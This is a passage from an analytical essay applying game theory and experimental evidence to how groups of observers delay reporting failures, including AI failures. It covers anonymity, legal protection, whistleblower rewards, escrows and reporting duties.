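An extra observer can speed up the report here. Suppose reporting costs Anna 10 units and Ben 40, and each has a 10% chance of being unable to report. If Anna is able to report, there is a 91% chance that she does so on the first day. If we add Cara, who is just like Ben, Anna is certain to report on the first day if she is able. She would be willing to wait only if the others reported at a combined rate of at least 10% a day, but Ben and Cara would report at a combined rate of only 5% because each would be waiting for the other.

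Kambe shows that the same happens when one eager person faces enough identical, less eager people. When the observers are more alike, adding someone less eager than the rest raises the chance of a first-day report or leaves it unchanged, as long as the more eager people are no more likely to be unable to report. He gives an exception, in which Ben would hold out first against Anna and then against a much less eager Cara. If a fourth person just like Cara joins, the two together would be too slow for Ben to hold out against, so Ben does all his reporting while Anna is still in the contest. This gives Anna more reason to wait, and the chance of a first-day report falls.

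These models assume that each person knows her own cost. But an employee may not know hers until she asks a lawyer what her confidentiality agreement forbids, and *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (Morath, 2011) shows that she may prefer not to ask. In its model, two people can learn their own costs for free before the waiting starts. Each can see whether the other has done so, but not what the other learned. If neither volunteers by a deadline, one of them is chosen at random to do the job.

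Suppose the deadline is in 15 days and each person's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 70 units. If neither knows their cost, each expects to lose 40 units by reporting at once and 35 by waiting for the draw (15 from the delay and an average of 20 from the draw), so both wait. If Anna learns that her cost is 10, she does better to report at once, since waiting would cost her 20. If it is 70, she waits. Knowing her cost reduces her expected loss from 35 units to 30. Ben, who still doesn't know his own cost, gains more. His expected loss falls from 35 to 17.5, because half the time Anna reports immediately. If he learned his cost too, Anna would have reason to wait a while when hers was low, in case his was also low, and his expected loss would rise to about 18.3.

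Morath finds that with a long deadline, both people do better to learn their costs. Ignorance also helps Ben only if the other person can see it, because it works by convincing her that he won't act. An employee who quietly avoids legal advice gains no such advantage.

### When more observers notice sooner

All these models start when the observers already know about the failure. A larger group may also find it earlier. Suppose that a person working alone would take *D* days on average to notice the failure, that people notice independently, and that whoever notices first tells the rest. With *n* people, the first notices after D/n days on average, and the waiting game then begins. With known and equal costs, the average time from the start of the failure to the first report is:

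D/n + (n − 1)c/(nw)

If a flaw appears only in unusual conversations and one person would need 200 days to notice it, a group of five reports it after 72 days instead of 200, because the gain from faster noticing outweighs the delay from free-riding. The delay is larger than the gain when the failure is easy to see. If one person would notice it in 20 days, a lone observer reports it after 20 days and a group of five after 36.

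| People who could notice | Hard to notice, known cost of 40 | Easy to notice, known cost of 40 | Easy to notice, hidden costs from 0 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| 2 | 120 days | 30 days | 23.3 days |
| 5 | 72 days | 36 days | 14.7 days |
| 50 | 43.2 days | 39.6 days | 1.9 days |

When costs are known, extra people speed up reporting exactly when one person alone would take longer than *c*/*w* (40 days here) to notice the failure. When costs are hidden and can be close to zero, a large group reports sooner than one person even if the failure is easy to see, although a pair still reports later.

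The assumption that the first person to notice tells the others matters, because if she is sure that nobody else has noticed and expects nobody to soon, she has no one to wait for and reports at once. Once she tells her colleagues, she has a reason to wait, since one of them might report in her place. Telling them may still be wise, because they could confirm what she saw or agree on who should report it, but without such an agreement it can delay the report.

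### When one report is not enough

A regulator or safety team that can't check a report may wait for a second one before it acts, and a company that pools users' complaints may look into a fault only when several match. This caution can be reasonable. Suppose two people could each see a suspected failure, which is real in 5% of cases. Each has a 50% chance of reporting it if it is real, and a 2% chance of reporting it by mistake or out of malice if it isn't. The failure is 40% likely to be real if only one of them reports it, and 97% likely if both do so independently.

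The corroboration threshold, written *k*, is the number of reports that the recipient needs. When *k* is above one, a lone report costs the reporter 40 units and achieves nothing. An observer who expects everyone else to stay silent would report in the basic game, but here she stays silent too. If all the observers expect silence from the others, nobody reports, even if all of them would gladly report together.

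In the one-night game, ending the failure is worth 200 units to each observer. If the regulator needs two reports and there are only two observers, neither can free-ride, because the failure continues unless both report. Each should report if she thinks the other is more than 20% likely to do so. It is stable for both to report, and also for both to stay silent.

With five observers, both fear and free-riding can keep an observer silent. If each of the others has less than a 6% chance of reporting, she does better to stay silent because her report is too likely to be the only one. If each has more than a 55% chance, she also does better to stay silent, because two of the others will probably report anyway. Between these figures, she does better to report. In one stable outcome, nobody reports. In the other, each observer reports with a probability of 55%, and the regulator receives at least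 two reports 87% of the time, about as often as it would receive at least one if one were enough.

The better outcome is worse in a group of fifty, where the regulator receives two reports only 73% of the time. Silence is also no easier to escape, because in either group an observer benefits from reporting only if she expects all the others combined to make at least about 0.25 reports on average.

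Observers are less likely to stay silent if they have time and can see one another's reports. In a pair where both must report, once Anna has reported, Ben knows that his report will end the failure, so he makes it. Anna can foresee this, so she reports at once. The pair produces both reports without delay, even though it would take 20 days to produce one if one were enough.

Larger groups still wait, and for longer than when one report is enough. With five observers, once one person has reported, it takes another 30 days on average for one of the other four to do so. The first reporter loses 40 units by reporting and another 30 during that wait, while each of the others expects to lose only 40 from then on. Reporting first is therefore 30 units worse than following, and the first report takes 24 days on average. The second report arrives after an average of 54 days, compared with 32 days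 for a single report when only one is needed. With fifty observers, the second report takes 78 days, compared with 39 for a single report.

This chain doesn't start when observers can't see one another's reports, because Anna's report can't encourage Ben if he never learns about it. If the observers are also unsure how many of the others care, each quiet week makes a second report seem less likely, and people who would once have joined in may give up.

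### Holding a complaint until another matches it

An information escrow is meant to deal with the fear of being the only one to report. A trusted third party stores each complaint unread and releases it only when another person files one about the same matter. If no match arrives, the accused organisation never learns that anyone complained.

In the one-night game with two observers, if Anna files with an escrow, she loses nothing unless Ben files too, in which case filing costs her 40 units and she gains 200. Filing is therefore never worse than silence, and it is better if there is any chance that Ben will file, so mutual silence is no longer stable.

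With five observers and a threshold of two, the escrow removes the fear of reporting alone, but each observer is still tempted to free-ride because two of the others may file without her. Each person files with a probability of 56%, and the regulator receives matched complaints 88% of the time, hardly better than the 87% the group could achieve without an escrow. The escrow's benefit is that the group can no longer get stuck with nobody reporting.

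These figures assume that an unmatched complaint does no harm to the person who files it, which requires a great deal of trust in whoever holds the complaint. Suppose that the effort of filing and the risk of a leak together amount to a loss of 2 units. In a pair, Anna would then file if she thought there was more than a 1.25% chance that Ben would. Some fear returns, but much less than without the escrow, when she needed a chance of 20%.

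An escrow can also make the second report better evidence. When reports are public, the second reporter may be following the first, so the recipient can't treat the two as independent. People who file with an escrow don't know whether anyone else has filed or what they wrote, so matching reports are more convincing.

The drawback of an escrow is that a second person has to notice the failure. Suppose five people would each take 200 days on average to notice it, independently of one another, and would file immediately. The first complaint arrives after 40 days on average, but the escrow holds it until the second arrives, after an average of 90 days. If only one person ever notices, the complaint stays sealed. An escrow could avoid this by releasing a lone complaint after a fixed period, but anyone who filed would again risk being the only person to complain.

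## What anonymity, legal protection and rewards do in the models

An information escrow spares people what they would lose by making a complaint that nobody else backs. Legal protection, anonymity and awards instead reduce what a reporter loses when a report goes ahead. We can model each of them in the waiting game as a change to *c*, the reporter's loss, which is 40 units in the running example, and calculate the new delay. The figures below are calculated this way, not measured, except where they come from a named source. They assume that *c* is known and the same for everyone, and that the loss from waiting is 1 unit a day, unless stated otherwise.

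### Protection against retaliation

A reporter always loses something, such as the time it takes to write the report, and she may also suffer retaliation. Her average cost is:

Cost of reporting = fixed cost + chance of retaliation × loss that nobody makes good

Suppose the fixed cost of reporting is 4 units and retaliation would cost her another 60. If the chance of retaliation is 60%, about the share in Beri and Baker's famous cases, her expected cost is 4 + 0.6 × 60 = 40 units.

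The expected delay falls in proportion to this cost. If a law halves the 60% chance of retaliation, the cost drops to 22 units, and the expected delay with five observers falls from 32 days to 17.6. If the chance stays at 60% but reporters can count on full and immediate compensation, only the fixed cost remains, and the expected delay is 3.2 days.

Real compensation is slower and less certain. Suppose the law promises to compensate an observer for the whole 60 units, but she thinks she has a 40% chance of winning her case, and money that arrives after years of litigation is worth half as much to her as money today. The promise is then worth 12 units, and she would still lose 48 if the company retaliated. Her cost of reporting is 32.8 units and the expected delay is 26 days, so the promise of full compensation removes less than a fifth of the delay. If the prospect of a lawsuit also lowers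 the chance of retaliation from 60% to 45%, the delay falls to 20 days. These are averages, and someone who couldn't pay her rent after a dismissal may give that risk more weight than its average suggests.

Protection also matters to a lone observer, although she has nobody to wait for. If it lowers her cost of reporting from 40 units to 22, she will report any failure that would otherwise last more than 22 days, instead of only those that would last more than 40.

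When costs are hidden, protection can shorten the delay much more in a large group than in a pair. If costs range from 20 to 60 units, fifty observers take 20.4 days to report. Protection that lowers everyone's cost by 20 units reduces the delay to less than a day, because some of the fifty can then report at almost no cost. The same protection reduces a pair's delay from 16.7 days to 6.7.

A law that covers only some of the observers can still help the rest. If it lowers Anna's cost of reporting to 10 units and leaves Ben's at 40, she becomes the obvious person to make the report. Even in the equilibrium where Ben is more likely to report first despite his higher cost, the delay falls from 20 days to 8.

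Retaliation may also depend on whether the report succeeds. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a model of Britain's National Health Service, assumes that a whistleblower always bears a personal cost and is also punished if her report is declined. Colleagues who openly supported her then lose reputation too. Under this assumption, a recipient who recognises true reports protects the people who make them. If the 60% chance of retaliation in the example is the chance that the recipient declines the report, halving it lowers the reporter's cost to 22 units, just as a law that halved retaliation would. It also means that more reports end the failure.

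### Anonymity and the number of suspects

Suppose that reports are anonymous, and that the employer responds to one by investigating a single person, chosen at random from the *n* people who knew about the failure. It punishes her only if she turns out to be the reporter. If the fixed cost is *c₀* and a named reporter would lose a further *L* on average through retaliation, then:

Cost of an anonymous report = c₀ + L/n

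In the example *c₀* is 4 units and *L* is 36.

| Observers | Cost of an anonymous report | Delay with anonymity | Delay without anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 units | None | None |
| 2 | 22 units | 11 days | 20 days |
| 5 | 11.2 units | 9 days | 32 days |
| 50 | 4.7 units | 4.6 days | 39.2 days |

Among groups of two or more, anonymity reverses the effect of group size, so larger groups report sooner. Extra observers give each person more colleagues to wait for, but they also make the reporter harder to identify, and in this example the second effect is stronger. In a very large group the delay approaches 4 days, the time it takes for the loss from waiting to equal the fixed cost. A lone observer gains nothing from anonymity because the employer knows only she could have reported.

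An anonymous reporter's protection depends on the number of suspects, which may be smaller than the number of observers. If five people know about a dangerous test result, but the report quotes a document that only two of them received, either of those two would lose 22 units by sending it, rather than the 11.2 they would lose if all five were suspects. A vaguer report would be safer to send but less convincing.

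Suppose another employer doesn't care whether it punishes the right person, and dismisses one of the *n* people at random after an anonymous report. The reporter's cost is still 4 units plus 36/n. But her silent colleagues now face the same expected loss of 36/n once anybody reports, so an observer who leaves the report to a colleague saves only the fixed cost of 4 units. The expected delay falls to 2 days in a pair and 3.2 days in a group of five, because letting a colleague report no longer lowers an observer's risk of dismissal.

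It can also make observers prefer that nobody reports. When two people observe a failure and one reports it, the one who stayed silent loses an average of 18 units. If the failure would end by itself within 18 days, she would rather wait for it to end, and she has a reason to talk her colleague out of reporting.

### What anonymity costs

Anonymity can make a report less likely to succeed, because the recipient may be unable to question the reporter or judge her by her reputation. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), a game-theoretic model of leaking, sets out several ways a leak can fail. The person the source approaches may not trust her. A fact-checker may alert an opponent, who suppresses the story. The opponent may also try to unmask the source, but the attempt takes resources and may fail. Imperfect anonymity may therefore protect a source if unmasking her would take more resources than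 it is worth to the opponent.

Suppose that the recipient acts on an anonymous report with probability *q*, and that an observer who fails can try again. It takes 1/q attempts on average to succeed, so the effective cost is:

Effective cost of reporting = c/q

With five observers, if the chance of action, *q*, is one half, the effective cost of an anonymous report rises from 11.2 units to 22.4, and the expected delay rises from 9 days to 18. The total is the same whether one person keeps trying or all five start waiting again after each failure. Anonymity still beats a named report that costs 40 units and always succeeds, as long as *q* is above 28%. With two observers, *q* has to be above 55%, because anonymity offers less protection.

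This calculation assumes that the reporter learns at once whether her report has failed. If she takes 30 days to find out, a one-half chance of action adds 30 days on average, so the five observers need 48 days to get a result, compared with 32 days with a named report.

Confidentiality is a compromise in which the recipient knows who the reporter is and can question her, but keeps her name secret. Suppose a confidential report always leads to action, the reporter's name has a 10% chance of leaking, and if it doesn't leak, the employer still investigates one of the five suspects. Her expected loss from reporting is then 14.1 units. Under these assumptions, confidentiality is better than anonymity if anonymous reports have less than about an 80% chance of leading to action.

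### A fixed award for the first report

Money can offset losses that the law doesn't prevent. The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki argues that bans on retaliation do not fully prevent it in practice, and that authorities should add rewards that reflect the risks whistleblowers take (quoted in Whistleblower Network News, *International criticism of whistleblower rewards shown to be unsubstantiated*).

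If the first reporter receives a fixed award *R* and nobody else receives anything, an observer who leaves the report to a colleague saves *c* but gives up *R*. The expected delay becomes:

Expected delay = (n − 1)(c − R)/(nw)

With five observers, an award of 20 units halves the delay to 16 days, and an award of 30 reduces it to 8. In the model, a guaranteed award of 20 units has the same effect as protection that lowers the reporter's cost by 20 units. Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, analyses how large such awards should be and points out that an award merely transfers wealth, while hiring police officers and investigators uses up real resources.

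When the award reaches 40 units, an observer no longer gains by leaving the report to a colleague. If the award is larger, she would rather make the report herself, so observers race to file first. But the race can also deter people from reporting. If all five observers file on the same morning, each bears the cost of 40 units and only one receives the award. With an award of 50, each can expect to receive 10. An observer who can't tell whether a colleague has already filed may therefore stay silent for fear of coming second.

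An award is also worth less if payment is uncertain. If only one true report in four leads to a payment, the award must be 80 units to offset a loss of 20. In a follow-up article, *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) concludes that rewards should rise with the chance that a true report will fail and with how much the whistleblower personally stands to lose. For instance, young employees at a start-up may need larger rewards than car workers about to retire, because the young employees have more future earnings to lose.

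In his earlier model, however, the best reward drops to zero when the personal cost of reporting is very high, because society is then better off tolerating the violation than inducing someone to bear that cost. The more harm the violation does, the higher the cost presumably has to be before the best reward is zero.

### When the award grows with the damage

Many awards are a share of the money the government recovers, so they may be larger the longer a fraud goes on. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a *qui tam* suit, and keep part of the proceeds. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Qui Tam*, a successful suit may bring triple damages, and a "first-to-file" rule blocks copycat suits.

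Suppose that the award starts at zero and grows by 2 units a day. An observer loses 1 unit for each day she waits, but the award for her own report grows by 2, so she gains by waiting. While the award is below 40 units, she would also be glad to see a colleague report first. The award reaches 40 units on day 20, so nobody has a reason to report before then.

On day 20 the award covers the cost of reporting, and from then on the person who reports does better than those who don't. Every observer would like to wait for a larger award, but each fears that a colleague will claim it first, so they all try to report on day 20. A lone observer has no rivals, so she gains 1 unit for every day she waits and stays silent until the award stops growing or she fears that the failure will be discovered without her.

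If the award grows by *g* units a day, and *g* is less than the daily loss from waiting, *w*, observers still report at random dates. They are more willing to wait, though, because the growth makes up for part of each day's loss. The expected delay is (n − 1)c/(nw − g).

| Observers | No award | Fixed award of 20 units | Award growing by 0.5 a day | Award growing by 2 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
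| 1 | None | None | None | Waits while the award grows |
| 2 | 20 days | 10 days | 26.7 days | 20 days |
| 5 | 32 days | 16 days | 35.6 days | 20 days |
| 50 | 39.2 days | 19.6 days | 39.6 days | 20 days |

The slow-growing award is worse than no award for every group of two or more. With five observers, an award that starts at zero has to grow by more than 1.25 units a day to do better than no award. The fast-growing award helps large groups and leaves the average for a pair unchanged, but it keeps silent a lone observer who would otherwise have reported at once.

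Depoorter and De Mot (2004), in *Whistle Blowing*, find the same weakness in a formal model of the False Claims Act. Because the reward depends on the sum recovered, a whistleblower has an incentive to let the fraud run longer than society would want. A race to report between whistleblowers only partly corrects this, since stigma and lost job prospects still hold them back. In their example, if these losses raise the cost of reporting from 40 units to 80, the race starts on day 40 instead of day 20. The defendants' lawyer raised a similar worry in oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Cochise Consultancy v. United States*, objecting that the lower court's reading of the Act would let a whistleblower conceal a fraud for a decade and still sue.

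*Caller Number Five and Related Timing Games* (Park and Smith, 2008) studies games in which a player's reward depends on how many others have moved before her. In a radio competition where the fifth caller wins, for example, listeners hold back at first because the earliest callers win nothing, but then worry about being too late. A regulator that needs two reports to complete a case, and pays only for the second, would create a similar game.

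Suppose three observers can't see whether the others have reported, and the second to report receives 40 units. To fit Park and Smith's model, suppose also that filing costs nothing and each observer loses 1 unit a day until she files. In one equilibrium, each has a one-quarter chance of filing during the first 15 days, and everyone who is left files together on day 15. Gradual filing can't continue until day 20, when the chance of being second would be highest, because each observer would do better to file just before the rest file together. In another equilibrium, all three file on the first day.

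Park and Smith's rewards don't grow over time, so their results don't include the race on day 20 for a growing award. But in both games, the fear that someone else will act first makes people act earlier than they would if they could count on the others to wait.

### Rewarding early reports

An award that shrinks over time speeds up reporting, whereas one that grows delays it. If the award starts at 20 units and loses 1 unit a day, five observers take 14 days on average to report, compared with 16 days for a fixed award of 20, and the regulator pays less.

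The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has a rule with a similar aim. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million, but can reduce an award if the whistleblower deliberately delayed. The law firm Constantine Cannon quotes a 2015 order in which the SEC reasoned that, without such reductions, whistleblowers could earn more by letting wrongful profits build up. The firm objects that a would-be whistleblower also needs time to learn about the programme, check the facts and protect herself. A regulator would have to distinguish this preparation from strategic waiting and know when she discovered the failure.

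A minimum sanction for awards gives observers another reason to wait. Suppose no award is available until day 30, when it jumps to 60 units. Even a lone observer would wait, because she would lose 40 units by reporting today but only 10 by reporting on day 30 (30 from the delay and 40 from reporting, less the award of 60). *Making Crime Pay* (Scheetz and Wall, 2019) reports data suggesting that some managers would delay in this way while a fraud was below the threshold for an award.

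### False reports and moral motives

An award may tempt people to report violations that never happened. In Givati's 2016 model, the best award first rises with this risk and then drops to zero. False reports can get innocent companies punished, which makes obeying the law less attractive, so deterring violations takes a larger award. But when the risk is high enough, an award of that size would very probably bring in a false report, so Givati concludes that offering none is better.

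False reports can also slow down true ones by making the recipient more sceptical. Suppose an award of 20 units attracts so many false claims that the chance of action on a true report falls from certainty to one half. A reporter then needs two attempts on average, which cost her 80 units, and receives 20 when she succeeds, so her net cost is 60 units. At that cost, five observers take 48 days, compared with 32 without an award. The award speeds up reporting only if true reports keep more than a two-thirds chance of leading to action.

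Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, reply that false reports have not been a major problem in several US programmes. In their model, severe retaliation calls for larger rewards, which call for tougher penalties for fraudulent reports. This works only if courts are accurate enough that honest whistleblowers need not fear the penalties. The choice of procedure may also help filter claims. Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction*, compare schemes in which whistleblowers go to court with schemes run by an agency, and ask which produces good information that doesn't get lost among poor reports. Having to bring a lawsuit gives people a reason to drop a weak claim, but it also burdens those with an honest one.

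Awards may also weaken moral motives. Suppose an observer would lose 55 units by reporting, but the satisfaction of doing her duty is worth 15 to her, so her net loss is 40. If any payment would destroy that satisfaction, an award of 10 units raises her net loss to 45, and the delay for five such observers rises from 32 days to 36. An award of 20 reduces the delay to 28 days. An award shortens the delay only if it is worth more than the satisfaction it replaces, so small awards are the most likely to lengthen it.

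Beri and Baker cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could expect 15–25% of the money recovered but named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. This suggests that people can still be morally motivated when they might receive a large payment, but a study of people who reported can't show whether the money discouraged others from reporting.

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, show that the best policy depends on why people report. They compare whistleblowers who want to clear their conscience, serve the public good, or make the wrongdoer suffer. They find that it is generally best not to impose the maximum penalty or to pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

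Of these three motives, only the wish to clear one's conscience removes the temptation to free-ride, since a colleague's report can't satisfy it. An award that weakened this motive would therefore do more damage than one that weakened the others.

### Bribes, and what happens inside the company

In an extension of his model, Givati considers an employer that could pay its staff to stay silent. Extra observers make this more expensive. If the first person to report would receive an award of 60 units at a cost of 40, the company has to offer each observer at least 20, and more if she also suffers from the failure. With five observers the total is at least 100 units, and the bribes fail if the company leaves out even one observer.

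The observers could also agree to wait for a larger award and share it. If the award grows by 2 units a day, a group of five would be worse off waiting, because together they lose 5 units a day. A pair would break even, and would gain if the award grew by 3 units a day. But once the award exceeds the cost of reporting, either of them can break the agreement and claim it alone.

Business groups and their lawyers worry instead that awards lead employees to bypass internal channels that could have fixed the problem sooner. Akin Gump's *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* proposes capping awards at 10% for people who sue under the False Claims Act without first reporting internally.

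*Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki 2018) finds that this objection holds only for large awards. In the model, an employee who sees a crime coming can report it internally, which makes the crime less profitable. The company then decides whether to go ahead, and if it does, the employee can go to the regulator. Without an external award, she would never go to the regulator, so the company commits the crime whether or not she reports internally. A moderate award makes her threat to go to the regulator credible, which gives her a reason to report internally first. If the award is very large, she would give up too much money by preventing the crime, and internal reporting falls to zero.

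In Iwasaki's numerical example, the probability of internal reporting peaks at 21%, with an award of 10 units. An award of 13 is best for society, because the extra deterrence outweighs the loss of internal reports. He assumes that the compliance department is incorruptible. If it were weak, less would be lost when employees bypassed it.

Companies may also respond by letting fewer people see the evidence. Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng model a manager who finds a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could repair it or report it to a regulator. According to McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, very large awards make the manager keep the information to himself, which makes both repairs and reports less likely. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) considers an employer who declines to hire a productive worker for fear of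 being reported.

Secrecy of this kind can outweigh the benefit of an award. In the earlier example of a flaw that is hard to notice, without an award, five people report the flaw after 72 days. If an award of 20 units leads the company to restrict access to two people, they notice the flaw after 100 days and take another 10 days to report it, so the award delays the report by 38 days.

### A duty to report

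A legal duty to report penalizes silence. Suppose that once somebody reports, each observer who kept quiet pays a fine of 20 units. A colleague's report then saves an observer 20 units instead of 40, and the expected delay halves, just as it would with an award of 20. But the authorities have to prove who knew. If they can do so only a quarter of the time, the expected fine is 5 units, and the expected delay with five observers is 28 days.

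A duty can also increase the delay if observers miss the deadline. If the authorities can identify only those who come forward, a late report exposes the reporter to a fine that her silent colleagues avoid. Reporting late costs her 60 units, and five observers who have all missed the deadline take another 48 days on average. An amnesty for late reporters would remove this problem but weaken the deadline. Because the duty binds only people who know about a failure, it also gives employees a reason not to look too closely at a worrying test result.

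## Experiments on group size and delay

If the basic models are right, each person in a larger group should be less likely to report, and the group should more often fail to report or take longer to do it. The public depends on whether anyone in the group reports and how soon, but many experiments measure only what individuals do.

### The seizure experiment

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that at least 38 people had witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had called the police. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) notes that later researchers found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. But the story prompted Darley and Latané to test whether people feel less responsible for helping when they know that others could help (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968).

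Each student in their experiment sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. All the other voices were recordings, including that of a young man who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his next turn came, he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and after 125 seconds his microphone went dead. The student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. An assistant was at the end of the hall, and the researchers timed how long the student took to leave her room. They stopped waiting after six minutes. They mainly varied how many people she believed had heard the seizure.

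| People who heard the seizure, as the student believed | Reported before the microphone went dead | Average time | Chance that at least one person in such a group reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only her) | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is a calculation, since only one real person heard each seizure. If each of *n* people reports with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Individuals were far less likely to report when they believed others had heard, but by this calculation the victim's chance of getting help was about the same in all three cases.

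The larger group was slower at first. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who believed they were the only listener had gone for help, but none of those who believed four others were listening had. After six minutes, all of the students who believed they were the only listener had reported, compared with 62% of those who believed there were four others. If five people each had a 62% chance of reporting and acted independently, the chance that at least one would report is 99%.

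These figures rest on only 13 students who believed they were alone and 13 who believed that four others had heard. Four of the students in the second group reported before the microphone went dead. If three had done so, the calculated chance of at least one report from a group of five would be 73%, and if five had, it would be 91%. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful outside the laboratory, where they can often see or hear one another react.

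The timing doesn't fit the basic waiting game, in which the chance of a report stays the same for as long as everyone is silent. Of the students who reported, 95% did so in the first half of the time available, and nobody reported more than three minutes after the seizure. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem to have calmly decided to leave the job to someone else. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided, torn between guilt at doing nothing and fear of making fools of themselves or ruining the experiment.

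Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did, although the figures suggest it had. People who explain afterwards why they kept quiet may therefore unintentionally leave out the effect of other observers.

In one variation, the other listener was a man who said he was a premedical student and sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. If people left the task to whoever was best placed to do it, we would expect the students to wait for him. All five students in this variation reported before the microphone went dead, taking 60 seconds on average. Five people are too few to show that his presence made them faster, but they showed no sign of deferring to him.

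### Paid games with up to a hundred players

Economists have since run the volunteer's dilemma with real groups playing for money, which lets them count how often nobody volunteers. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play it 20 times in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that larger groups will more often have no volunteer, but this became less common as group size increased. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* cites work by Pol Campos-Mercade (2021) for the same pattern.

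Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. She connected laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and had 648 people play the game once. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid €5 in some groups and €8 in others. The figures in brackets are predictions from the formula for the one-shot game.

| Group size | Volunteered at a cost of €5 | Volunteered at a cost of €8 | Groups with at least one volunteer |
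|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% (29%) | 20% (11%) | 67% at €5, 41% at €8 |
| 15 | 20% (4.8%) | 11% (1.6%) | All 12 |
| 39 | 23% (1.8%) | 23% (0.6%) | Both |
| About 100 | 21% (0.7%) | 18% (0.2%) | Both |

Under the formula, the largest groups have about a 50% chance of having no volunteer when volunteering costs €5, and an 80% chance when it costs €8. But all 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer. Luck played a small part, since a group of 15 has no volunteer about 17% of the time if 11% of people volunteer. In a group of 100, with roughly a fifth of people volunteering, it is practically impossible for nobody to volunteer.

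The prediction about individuals didn't hold up well either. At a cost of €5, the share who volunteered fell from 31% in groups of three to 20% in groups of 15, then stayed about the same in larger groups. The drop was only weakly significant. The higher cost clearly discouraged people only in groups of three.

This reliability came with duplicated effort. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 for something that one of them could have provided. Even so, groups with 15 or more members earned 83–96% of what they would have earned with exactly one volunteer. Groups of three earned 61% at the lower cost and 34% at the higher one, mostly because so many had no volunteer.

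### Teams of 300 at work

The workers in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) believed they were doing an ordinary job, whereas players in a laboratory know they are in an experiment. The researchers hired them through a German online labour market and paid them €0.90 to rate 30 user comments for hate speech. They then told each worker that her team needed one volunteer to rate another 30, and that every member would receive a further €0.90 if anyone volunteered. The teams had 3, 30 or 300 members, and workers could not see whether a teammate had already volunteered.

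Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, with no significant difference between team sizes. Most had noticed their team's size, since about 93% recalled it correctly afterwards. The bonus also influenced them, since 68% agreed to do the extra work when it depended only on their own decision, compared with 27% when there was no bonus. Being able to rely on teammates therefore lowered the rate from 68% to about 53%, whether workers had two teammates or 299.

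Workers who thought a teammate was more likely to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, which is the reverse of free-riding. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people don't want to look selfish, to themselves or to the employer, when they expect others to help. Workers in teams of 300 put the chance that someone else would volunteer at 71% on average, when it was practically 100%, so they overestimated how much their own decision mattered. This error explains only part of why volunteering rates were so similar in teams of such different sizes.

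The purpose of the work seems to have mattered more. The ratings were for real research on hate speech. In an additional experiment, the researchers told workers that volunteering served no purpose beyond the money, and group size then affected how many volunteered. Someone who has seen a dangerous AI failure has a purpose beyond money, which is a reason to expect group size to matter less to her than it does in an abstract game. She also risks far more than the 15 minutes or so of work that a second round would have taken.

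### When some people can act more cheaply

In experiments, people are less likely to volunteer when it costs them more. This contradicts the paradox of unequal costs, in which the person with the higher cost volunteers more often. Kopányi-Peuker reports that Healy and Pate (2018) found this when they varied costs in groups of two and six. Diekmann's earlier experiments gave the same result.

It is less clear why people behave this way. The earlier explanation was that players settle on the safer arrangement, in which the low-cost player volunteers. This was the safer arrangement in every version of the game that Diekmann tested, so players should always have followed it. Kawagoe and colleagues reanalysed his data and found that players did not do so consistently. The explanation failed again in their new experiments, which included a three-person version. Neither a model in which people dislike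 unequal outcomes nor one in which they think only a few steps ahead accounted for all the results.

The model that fit best assumes that players usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, and do so less often when the mistake would reduce their payoff more. Kawagoe and colleagues interpret the behaviour as roughly a blend of the mixed equilibrium and random choice, in proportions that vary with the payoffs. This suggests that the person with the least to lose by reporting a failure is the most likely to report it, but not so reliably that her colleagues can safely assume she has.

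### Experiments with a running clock

Most of these games have a single moment of decision, so they can show whether a group fails to act but not how long it waits. In the experiments most relevant to delay, players have a period in which to act, and the game ends as soon as one of them does.

Kopányi-Peuker summarises two of these experiments. Babcock and colleagues (2017) gave groups of three people two minutes for one of them to make an investment that would benefit all three. Everyone could see whether anyone had invested yet. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those the investment came in the last moments, so about 28% of all groups acted earlier. More groups succeeded than the mixed equilibrium predicts.

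That timing makes sense if players lost nothing by waiting within the two minutes. The daily loss, *w*, is then zero until the deadline, so in theory nobody has a reason to act earlier. The last few seconds resemble the one-shot game, in which some groups fail because each member expects another to act. Observers of an AI failure could face a similar situation if the harm begins only when the company releases the model. They would have little reason to report until the release was close, and some groups would fail to report in time.

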